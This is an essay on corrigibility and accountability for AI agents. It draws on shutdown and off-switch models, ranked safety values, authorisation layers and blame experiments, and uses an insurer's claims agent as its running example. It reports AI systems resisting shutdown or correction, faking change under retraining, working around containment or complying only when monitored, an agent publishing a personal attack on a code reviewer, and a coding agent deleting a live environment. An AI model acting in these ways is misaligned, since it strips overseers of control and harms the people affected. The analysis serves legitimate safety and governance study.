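Soares and colleagues tried to design a corrigible agent in a simple model, where the agent gets one reward for its task and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the task is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it is worth 15, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If it is worth 10, the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no particular reason to keep the button working. They did not find a design that met all their requirements.

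Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends an agent that wants to shut down. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off and harm nobody. Goldstein thinks the danger that it would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. However, this would be an odd model of accountability, because the agent would regard being shut down as a reward.

The law has little experience of machines that resist control. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum. Managers and engineers devised the scheme that let Volkswagen's diesel cars cheat in emissions tests. Some AI systems, by contrast, have themselves worked around attempts to stop or contain them, in controlled tests and outside the laboratory.

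### The right to correct

Corrigibility overlaps with accountability, but something can have either without the other. An engineer can recalibrate a thermostat, but it cannot explain anything. A government minister has to explain her decisions to parliament and can lose her job, but parliament may not alter what she cares about, and she could rightly resist if it tried. In this respect corrigibility requires more than human accountability does, which is easier to justify if AI systems have no interests of their own.

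In another respect, corrigibility demands less than accountability does. Under the 2015 definition, an intervention is corrective if the system's creators regard it as corrective. They don't have to apply a standard, hear the agent's account or have any right to judge it. Suppose the insurer decides that its agent approves too many valid claims and pays the developer to retrain it to refuse a tenth of them. A corrigible agent would cooperate with this as readily as with retraining to respect the 5,000-euro limit. Soares and colleagues were asking the technical question of how to build an agent with no incentive to resist, and they took the programmers' authority for granted.

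More recent work does raise the question of authority. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use corrigibility to turn an AI system away from socially beneficial goals and towards private ones. It recommends care in deciding who may update the system, how, and through which channels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows all instructions, even malicious ones. It describes building a corrigible agent with ethical limits against misuse as an unsolved problem. An agent could meet the 2015 definition and still be submissive towards its creators.

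### Deferring because of uncertainty

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give an agent its own reason to accept a human's judgement. In their game, a robot wants to do whatever is good for a human but is not sure what that is. It has thought of an action and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

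Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 20. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by waiting, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

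Now suppose she makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she gets it wrong, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is more than 0 as long as *e* is below about 0.43. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more reliable the human judge must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the robot is 95 per cent sure, acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, where *e* is the judge's error rate. Waiting is better only if *e* is below about 0.095, so a judge who is wrong one time in ten is no longer reliable enough. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure, she must be wrong less than about once in 500 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt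 at all has no reason to wait for anyone who might choose wrongly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an agent can also be confident and wrong, and language models often overstate their confidence. Designers can't solve this by making an agent doubt everything, because such an agent would be of little use.

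An agent can also be uncertain about how to achieve its goal and still not accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine one that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

A duty to accept judgement does not weaken as the agent becomes more confident. If the claims agent has this duty, it must refer a claim for 7,200 euros even when it is certain that the claim is invalid. Following the duty can give a worse result than acting without referral. Suppose the human judge is wrong one time in five, and the agent is 95 per cent sure and its confidence is accurate. Waiting is then worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5, so each referral loses 1.1.

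But suppose such actions really turn out well only 60 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.2, so each referral gains 5.2. A rule that the agent must always wait has a net benefit if the agent is overconfident to this extent in more than about 17.5 per cent of cases. The agent is badly placed to judge how often it is overconfident, because its own confidence is in doubt. The insurer can estimate this by comparing the agent's past confidence with how the claims turned out.

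### Ranking the values

In Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deference doesn't depend on such a calculation. The agent has five values in a fixed order, and most correspond fairly closely to a part of accountability.

| Value, from highest to lowest | What it favours | Part of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Proposing an action and waiting for the human's decision | Accepting the forum's judgement |
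| Access to the switch | Leaving the human's ability to shut the agent down unchanged | Keeping consequences possible |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | Giving an account |
| Caution | Avoiding effects that permanently remove options | Leaving the forum able to put things right |
| The task | Doing the agent's ordinary work well | Performing the role |

Nayebi gives each value a weight, with gaps large enough that lower values cannot outweigh deference. Suppose the task's score can range from −20 to 20, and the weights are 83 for deference, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 1 for the task. The agent scores 1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts at once, so acting loses it 2 × 83 = 166 points. In return, it could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 40 for the task, or 165 in all. (It gains nothing on access to the switch, because waiting leaves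 the switch alone.) Acting would therefore not be worthwhile even if the agent were completely certain about the task.

Perez reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of values cannot make obedience to a shutdown command absolute, since no finite penalty for disobeying would be large enough. Nayebi can use finite weights only because the reward for the task is capped.

Taken literally, the highest value would make the claims agent ask about every claim, saving the insurer very little work. The insurer could ask for proposals only on large claims, as it already does through its limit.

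Truthfulness is the weakest match. Nayebi's model checks the agent's statements against the state of the world and what the agent has observed, so a false statement about the surveyor's photographs would count against it. But an agent that says nothing receives the maximum score, and the model does not cover statements about the agent's own reasons. Such an agent would therefore not lie to a forum, but it would have no obligation to explain itself.

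Nayebi proves that an agent with exactly these values is corrigible in a single round of the game. In longer games, the chance of a violation stays small if the agent's learned values and its planning are accurate enough. The proof does not show how to train a language model to have these values, and Nayebi says the work is not a ready-made solution for current models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds no result that settles whether training makes corrigibility stable. It cites Paul Christiano's argument that training can correct small departures from corrigibility, so a nearly corrigible system tends to become more corrigible. It also cites Joe Carlsmith, who leaves open whether training tends to produce systems that protect their own goals.

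Nayebi also shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible, but that people can feasibly check a limited number of steps. A forum therefore has reason to inspect an agent regularly rather than rely on a single certificate.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. An agent that always waits for approval can still do net harm if its overseer approves harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume, among other things, that the overseer is vigilant and shuts the agent down whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping. Even then, the model counts only benefit to a single human, so if that human is the insurer's manager, a customer's ruined kitchen matters only as much as the manager cares about it.

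### Serving whoever is in control

An agent is unconditionally corrigible if it accepts any correction from whoever controls it. The main objection is that it would serve a bad controller as faithfully as a good one. A manager who wants to deny valid claims normally needs staff to do it, and some of them may object, resign or tell a journalist. Rulers have similarly depended on officials and soldiers. An agent that never refuses would remove this obstacle for anyone who controls it, including someone who stole the passwords.

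In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that corrigibility should be an AI system's only goal. He thinks any other goal, even a good one, gives the system a reason to resist change, and that a slight distortion in that goal could become catastrophic once the system is powerful enough. Harms admits that his plan is extremely dangerous and would rather slow the development of AI. The agent he proposes would be amoral, so the outcome would depend on the people correcting it, and it would have no moral objection if they abused their position.

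A conditionally corrigible agent would accept only legitimate corrections. For example, it might accept a change only if its designers would have approved of it with full information. Good employees behave somewhat like this when they follow instructions but refuse to falsify the accounts. But the agent would then decide for itself which corrections are legitimate, and the faulty values that make a correction necessary may also make it look illegitimate. A claims agent that cared only about speed might conclude that its designers, if fully informed, would have wanted speed too.

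Even an agent with sound values would make mistakes. Suppose one correction in 1,000 is illegitimate, and the agent blocks 95 per cent of the illegitimate corrections but also 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 corrections, it would block 95 of the 100 illegitimate ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. About 98 per cent of the corrections it blocked would be legitimate.

These figures depend on abuse being rare, which it would not be after a coup or the theft of a model. But to act differently in such a situation, the agent would have to recognise it, and someone who wanted the agent to resist its rightful overseers could fake the evidence. An agent that could reliably tell legitimate rulers from illegitimate ones would also need such good judgement that people would seldom have to correct it.

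### Refusing without resisting

The agent could instead refuse to help with a correction but not resist it. Suppose the developer asks the claims agent to write training examples that would teach it to reject valid claims, and the agent openly refuses. If engineers then write the examples themselves and retrain it, the agent does not sabotage the training, copy itself elsewhere or pretend to have changed. It acts like a conscientious objector who refuses to fight but appears at the court martial. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this position.

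This makes the agent's errors much less harmful. In the example with 100,000 corrections, each of the 4,995 mistaken objections would cause a delay and perhaps some extra work, but would not stop the correction. It also makes abuse a little harder, because people have to do the work themselves and the agent's objection may leave a record for a forum to find.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) work out when people should be able to override a machine's refusal to obey an ordinary command. They think a machine must always give reasons for refusing, and that users may override a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. If a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, a passenger who urgently needs to get to a hospital can insist, but must show the authority to do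 so and accept liability. This suits accountability well because the machine gives an account before anyone acts and an identifiable person answers for the override.

Slavkovik and colleagues are less convincing on ethical refusals, which they would let users override too, after a dialogue with the machine. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. Like the bystanders, the people who would receive the emails have not consented to the harm, so it is hard to see why the user should have the final say.

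Refusal without resistance also depends on somebody else being able to do the work. The only surgeon on an island can prevent an operation just by declining to perform it. Similarly, if developers came to rely on AI systems to run their training, an open refusal could block a correction as effectively as sabotage. To prevent this, a developer could keep enough human staff to do the retraining, or a separate AI system that hardly ever refuses. But such a system would be nearly unconditionally corrigible, so somebody would have to protect it from misuse.

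### Fixed tests of legitimacy

Another approach is to decide in advance how the agent should recognise a legitimate correction. For example, the claims agent could accept retraining only if both the insurer and an outside auditor had signed the order and a regulator could inspect the record. The agent would check the signatures without having to judge anyone's motives. Hanazawa's *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with Claude, defends a similar approach, drawing on Hart's view that a law can be valid because of how people enacted it, whether or not its content is morally right.

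Software around the agent could do the checking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats as system-level corrigibility a layer of software that lets principals revoke, narrow or override an agent's permissions. This would work even if the agent's values were poor, provided the agent could not get around the software. But checking credentials does not reveal whether an agent is meeting its measured objective while defeating the intended one. The paper also notes that authorisation researchers assume agents will obey such controls, while safety researchers worry about agents that comply only when monitored.

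Like all formal rules, procedural tests can pass a bad correction or fail a good one. An agent that accepted only orders issued under published rules might have rejected the US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 because, as Perez notes, the government neither published the order nor stated its legal basis. That would have been a dangerous mistake if a cyberattack really had been imminent.

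The agent could reduce this risk by applying a weaker test to requests to stop it than to requests to modify it. Perez's study of older technologies supports this. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is easy to recognise and stopping is generally safe. A chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in the right order, because an abrupt stop could cause the release they want to prevent. Pausing the claims agent is more like stopping the escalator, so any supervisor could be allowed to do it. Changing its values is harder to reverse and easier to abuse, which justifies requiring two signatures.

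A pause can still do harm. Riders can fall when an escalator stops suddenly, and customers with flooded homes would have to wait for their money. The power to pause should therefore come with a duty to explain the pause soon afterwards.

### Review from outside

The agent could also leave questions of legitimacy entirely to others. It would accept corrections from its developer or operator, and an independent body would examine whether the corrections were justified. Perez argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice and that a button alone is not enough. The law has to settle who may stop the system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts.

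Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody did. When the harm was physical or the system was agentic, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it. When the harm was economic, they mostly had some means, but nobody had clear authority to use them. The claims agent is agentic and its harms are economic, but the insurer could have paused it at any time, so a lack of clear authority seems the more likely problem. Perez also examined forty sets of rules and guidelines on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system.

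Outside reviewers can hear evidence that the agent never sees, and can question the people who ordered a correction. If the developer has kept the old weights, reviewers can also have a bad correction reversed. But the reversal may come too late for customers whose valid claims the retrained agent has already refused. Reviewers should therefore examine major changes to an agent's values before they take effect.

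Review fails if the people who control the agent also control the reviewers, as when a government has taken over its own courts. This case most worries critics of unconditional corrigibility. Fixed tests would not help much, since such a government could supply the required signatures. If the agent openly refused, the government would still lose its help until it had retrained the agent.

These three arrangements work better together. The claims agent could stop for any supervisor, accept modification only through a known procedure, and openly refuse to help with a change it considered wrong. Reviewers would have to consider its objection but could overrule it. This would be closer to accountability than corrigibility as defined in 2015, because the people correcting the agent would also have to follow rules and answer for what they did.

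People cannot yet reliably tell an agent with good values from one that merely believes its values are good. If both resisted correction when every institution around them had failed, people would have no safe way to trust either. An agent with good values could recognise this and accept correction for that reason, although resisting may be right in principle. Rost similarly suggests that a very capable system might accept limits to keep people's trust.

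## What happens to the responsibility of people and firms

When a regulator asks about the twelve closures, the insurer's easiest answer is that the agent made them. Critics fear that calling an AI system accountable would make this answer seem legitimate. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls this tactic "responsibility laundering".

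In Schiavi's example, an AI agent built with the OpenClaw platform submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library. A volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. This is a weak excuse because the operator was responsible for the lack of oversight.

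*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Air Canada tried a similar excuse before a tribunal. Its chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger 812 Canadian dollars.

Leaving the machine out of the account can hide just as much. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in one of the company's services. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that no human could have stopped the agent in time. A fuller account would include the agent's choice to delete the environment, the permissions that allowed it, and the fact that nobody had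 extended Amazon's two-person approval rule to AI agents. Defenders of the proposal can argue that naming the agent's act makes it easier to see what the people around it did.

### How people judge a machine that causes harm

Both sides are partly predicting how people will react, and researchers can test those predictions. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story in which Jarvis used a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a farm employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and the weather determined whether anyone fell ill.

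Participants rated the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot or a human, but they blamed the robot slightly less. With the other factors set aside, the type of agent accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with about 22 per cent for Jarvis's knowledge.

Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain diluted the fertiliser. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm may prompt people to look for a responsible human. That would be reassuring, because the excuse "the system did it" would then be least convincing when the harm is worst. But Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, so the experiment could not show whether participants blamed anyone else instead.

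*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with about 200 Americans, that used real defendants' details and measured eight kinds of responsibility separately. Participants judged AI programs and human judges, which advised on bail in one experiment and decided it in the other. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its decision, and least that it should take the blame or pay compensation. They rated the duty to justify 0.17 points lower for AI advisers than for human advisers, but their ratings for AI and human decision-makers did not differ significantly.

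Like the proposal, these participants distinguished owing an explanation from deserving blame. However, they made the same distinction for human judges, so they may just have thought that few of the decisions deserved blame. They held humans more responsible than AI programs for carrying out and overseeing the task, but blamed the two about equally.

A larger study found a much bigger difference between humans and machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, machines scored 1.48 for responsibility and humans 2.34. The type of agent accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation. Machines scored 1.42 and humans 2.41 for how much participants wanted to punish them. A smaller survey of 244 people,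 chosen to resemble the population, gave similar results.

Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they generally doubted that this would deter the machines or satisfy anyone's desire for retribution. They were more hopeful that machines could learn from their wrongful actions. But participants who thought machines could learn were no keener to punish them, which is evidence against the idea that by "punishment" participants meant something like retraining.

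Participants also held the people and companies around the machine responsible. However, *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing developers and users may not give people the satisfaction they want. A company could exploit the desire for satisfaction by publicly deleting a model and changing nothing else.

The results probably conflict partly because the experiments used different stories. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) review earlier experiments and find that people tend to blame self-driving cars more than human drivers, but blame humans and AI about equally in healthcare. Any one of these studies is a weak basis for predicting how customers would react to a claims agent.

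### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could give everyone a high score. When a user had merely told the system to make money, 50 participants gave the system an average of 78 and the user 45, a fairly large difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. When the user had ordered the hacking, another group gave the system 47 and the user 87. People therefore seem to consider who chose the harmful means when they assign blame.

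In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm, despite the AI system's prominent role. They judged the user less severely than participants in the earlier experiment had, especially when the user had only asked for money, but their view of the AI system hardly changed.

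In the last experiment, which is more worrying, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The groups compared were recruited for separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, an insurer might look less responsible if it described its claims agent as six specialised programs rather than one.

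Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw an AI system as having a mind blamed it more and held the human less accountable. If this effect is real, language that makes a program sound like a person could help the firm behind it by reducing the blame it receives. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found at most a weak link between seeing minds in everyday AI systems and blaming the AI, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 that could easily be due to chance.

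Their main experiment tested where people shift the machine's share of the blame when they cannot give it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident. Each juror divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that provided it (the deployer). About 36 per cent of those in the analysis gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Everyone then learned that the law does not let an AI system bear fault, and divided the fault again.

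Three jurors began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, and ended with very different ones.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, and another raised everybody's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's share by 15 points and lowered the deployer's by 10. If the victim had lost 100,000 dollars and the court deducted her share of the fault, she could recover 90,000 dollars under the first juror's division but only 75,000 under the third's.

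Of the 97 divisions of fault that had originally given the AI a share, 71 (73 per cent) gave more to the victim, the user or both once the AI was taken off the list. In 26 of the 95 cases where the comparison was possible (27 per cent), the increase was more than proportional. No group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. But the result is awkward for critics who want to leave machines out of accounts of what went wrong, because victims may then get the blame instead. A forum that never mentioned the claims agent, for example, might fault the customer for not sending better photographs.

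### Practitioners who cannot say who is accountable

People who work with AI also struggle to say who should answer for it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side). One engineer said that in traditional software, line 300 of a particular file might clearly have caused a problem, but that with AI "it is difficult to point the finger at someone". A researcher wondered whether a developer was still accountable for a model that had been learning from new data for six months. Some interviewees did not know about the professional standards that supposedly applied to them. None of the 15 papers in the accompanying literature review had mentioned this problem.

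Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues used interviews and papers to identify 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable. These include managers who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene, and responsibility that is spread across many companies. The interviews came from a broader project, so they cannot show how common each condition is.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues also challenge the proposal directly. They think an AI system cannot understand, experience or internalise consequences, and that accountability aimed at such an actor is "conceptually incomplete". They think better engineering will not change this. They found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case of the OpenClaw agent, which posted an apology for its attack on Shambaugh but immediately continued submitting code elsewhere.

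Even if no sanction can make an AI system suffer, retraining can still change what it does. But its accountability seems "incomplete" because it usually cannot carry out its own correction, compensate anybody or reopen a claim, so a forum needs people who can. In the OpenClaw case, nobody could identify the operator for over a week, so Shambaugh could read the agent's apology but could not get anyone to change its instructions.

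### Taking answerability

Kiener has suggested that people can sometimes fill such a gap voluntarily, by *taking answerability*. Someone makes herself answerable for harm that an AI system caused just by declaring that she is, much as she can create an obligation by making a promise. She can do this before or after the harm. She then owes the people affected an explanation, and perhaps an apology or precautions against a repetition. They can release her from these obligations, which gives them some control over what happens next.

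Kiener developed the idea partly in reply to Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who proposed that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener thinks nobody can take on blame like this, because whether the commander deserves blame depends on whether she was at fault, not on whether she accepted it. An obligation to explain, by contrast, does not imply fault.

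A firm might still find a junior employee willing to answer for everything. Kiener partly prevents this by limiting the power to answer for a system to people who were involved in developing or using it, and he thinks their answering for it is worth more the closer and more important their involvement was. Another weakness is that people may decline. Kiener would address this by making answerability a condition of certain jobs, so that whoever becomes head of claims, for example, agrees to answer for the claims agent too.

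Schiavi wants something similar, a publicly named "human-of-record" who authorises what an agent may do and can pause it without penalty. Without the power to pause, the named person would only be a convenient scapegoat. Medsker and Virmani say that many arrangements for human approval already have this problem, because they ask reviewers to sign off without enough time or information to refuse.

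### The duties of those who set the instructions

Volunteering to answer for an agent's actions is useful when nobody is already answerable for them. According to Baum and colleagues, the person who sets the agent's task and limits is normally answerable, whether or not she volunteers. Her role gives her a prospective duty to guard against certain harms. She cannot watch every step of an agent that handles dozens of items an hour, so she fulfils the duty by writing suitable instructions, checking what the agent has done and revising the instructions when they fall short.

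Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines requests for meetings one by one, each for a plausible reason, until a student has lost contact with her supervisor. No single refusal looks serious, so the supervisor could see the problem only by examining the pattern across messages.

If her instructions were reasonable and she inspected the agent's work conscientiously, she still owes the student an explanation but does not deserve blame. She may deserve blame if she wrote careless instructions or never looked at the results. If the instructions were good but the system could not follow them, the company that provided it must answer for the failure. If nobody can properly oversee a system, Baum and colleagues think it should not be deployed.

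More than one of these parties may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say that giving one party a large share of responsibility does not leave less for the others. Two burglars who carry a piano out of a house together are not each half responsible for the theft. The experiments suggest that people find this hard to keep in mind. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the user less harshly when another party appeared, even though they did not have to divide a fixed total, as jurors did in the study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues.

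### Rules that keep firms liable

Someone has to pay the damages, and courts often divide them. The law can already recognise an employee's wrong while still holding the employer liable. In the American case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total, 64 per cent, put the employer over Pennsylvania's 60 per cent threshold for having to pay all the damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues point out that courts could treat an AI system's share in the same way. Finding fault with the agent would then increase what the insurer owes.

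California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. A court can also still find that the agent broke a rule, as long as the defendant does not use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

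Other rules concern how developers and deployers share liability. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between them by relative fault. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer so far. In the European Union, strict liability for defective products will cover AI products released from 9 December 2026. This will help people injured by a product more than customers whose only loss is an unpaid claim.

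Dividing liability can leave a victim without full compensation. Suppose a customer lost 7,200 euros through a wrongful closure, and a court finds the insurer 60 per cent at fault and the developer 40 per cent. If each owes only its own share and the developer has gone bankrupt, she receives 4,320 euros. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all 7,200 from the insurer, which must then try to recover 2,880 from the developer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues favour this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, because it protects victims when jurors assign too much fault to a user who cannot pay.

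### Two accounts of the same twelve claims

Suppose that the agent wrongly closed two large claims in its first week and ten more over the next five weeks. The head of claims had set its limits carefully but never checked the results, and a check at the end of the first week would have exposed the problem. The agent and the insurer can both be accountable for all twelve closures, because the agent had to refer each large claim and the insurer had to make sure that humans decided it. The agent breached its rule twelve times, and a forum can examine why and have it retrained. The head of claims owes all twelve customers an answer. She may have a good excuse for the first two closures, but she is probably to blame for the other ten. The insurer should reopen all twelve claims whoever was at fault.

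None of these findings reduces another. If the agent ignored a clear instruction and nobody checked its work for six weeks, neither failure explains the other. An insurer that only introduced weekly checks would still have a faulty agent. The forum should therefore judge each party by its own duty and use percentages only to decide who pays.

It also has to decide whom to question first. The insurer would probably like to start with the agent, because investigating its training and reasoning could take months. But a customer with a ruined kitchen needs her claim reopened, and the insurer can do that before anyone knows why the agent closed it.
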